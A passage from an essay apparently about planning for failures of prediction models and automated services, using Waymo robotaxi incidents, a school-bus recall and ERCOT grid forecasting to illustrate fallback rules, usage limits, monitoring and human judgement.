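Judson and Poulin distinguish situational surprise, an unlikely event that people knew could happen, from fundamental surprise, an event that contradicts their understanding of the system. No list of scenarios can cover fundamental surprises. They therefore recommend planning for the loss of a service whatever the cause. A water supply can fail because of a burst pipe, contamination, a cyberattack or something unanticipated, but in every case people have to manage without water. In the same way, users of a prediction model can plan for a day when the forecast is missing or worthless.

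Brown recommends reverse stress tests, like the one euro area banks carried out in 2026. He asks groups of staff from different departments to work out the most plausible path to each of several catastrophes, beginning with junior employees, who often know things their managers don't. After a few rounds, the groups find bottlenecks that many of the paths share. Waymo's remote-assistance desk looks like one such bottleneck, since a power cut, a huge crowd and a flood could all leave many cars needing help at once.

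**Fallback rules** determine what a system does when its confidence is low. A driverless car usually stops and asks for help, which is sensible for one car but caused much of the trouble when hundreds did it. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about power cuts so they would cross dark junctions more decisively. That should shorten the queue for help, but it also means fewer human checks at each junction. Fallbacks also need testing in the conditions where people would rely on them. Lurie's letter cited reports that the manual overrides intended for public safety staff "did not work as designed" on 4 July.

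Limits on use keep a model out of conditions it may not handle. When a storm approached the Bay Area in November 2026, Waymo tracked it, reduced its fleet and then paused the service at around 11 am. One car still blocked a flooded intersection and another broke down, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026). Such limits depend on someone recognising the danger in time, often with the help of another forecast. During a blackout, the electricity company's estimates of when power would return were too optimistic, and Waymo also wanted passengers to finish their journeys before it suspended service.

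Withdrawing a service can also harm the people who rely on it. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies transport, told ABC7 San Francisco that keeping robotaxis away from big events might work in the short term but not permanently, because janitors still have to get home at night and emergency room technicians still have to reach the hospital. A grid operator is even less able to stop forecasting, since it needs some estimate of the next day's demand.

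**Monitoring** can catch failures that testing missed, as it did with Waymo's cars and school buses. The cars already had a feature to avoid blocking buses. In August 2025, a software release changed how they predicted the behaviour of other road users. The software then wrongly classified some cars that had stopped for a school bus as being in the way, and they drove off while its warning lights were still flashing. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), field monitoring picked up the first known case on 22 September. Waymo began installing a fix on 5 November and finished on 17 November. There were no collisions, but the cars received 12 citations in the meantime. Monitoring works this well only when the early failures are mild, because it comes too late if the first failure is a disaster.

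**Human judgement** is the most flexible safeguard, and ERCOT's staff used it during Winter Storm Elliott when they noticed that their forecasts were too low. But people are slow, and employing enough of them for the worst day leaves most of them idle the rest of the time. Bilal Mahmood, one of the San Francisco supervisors who called the hearing, compared the roughly 50 minutes that city staff had spent on hold with the 30 seconds he said the law requires. He wanted Waymo to be able to expand its workforce quickly in a crisis. The company declined to say at the hearing how many remote operators it had per car or when it would be able to respond faster.
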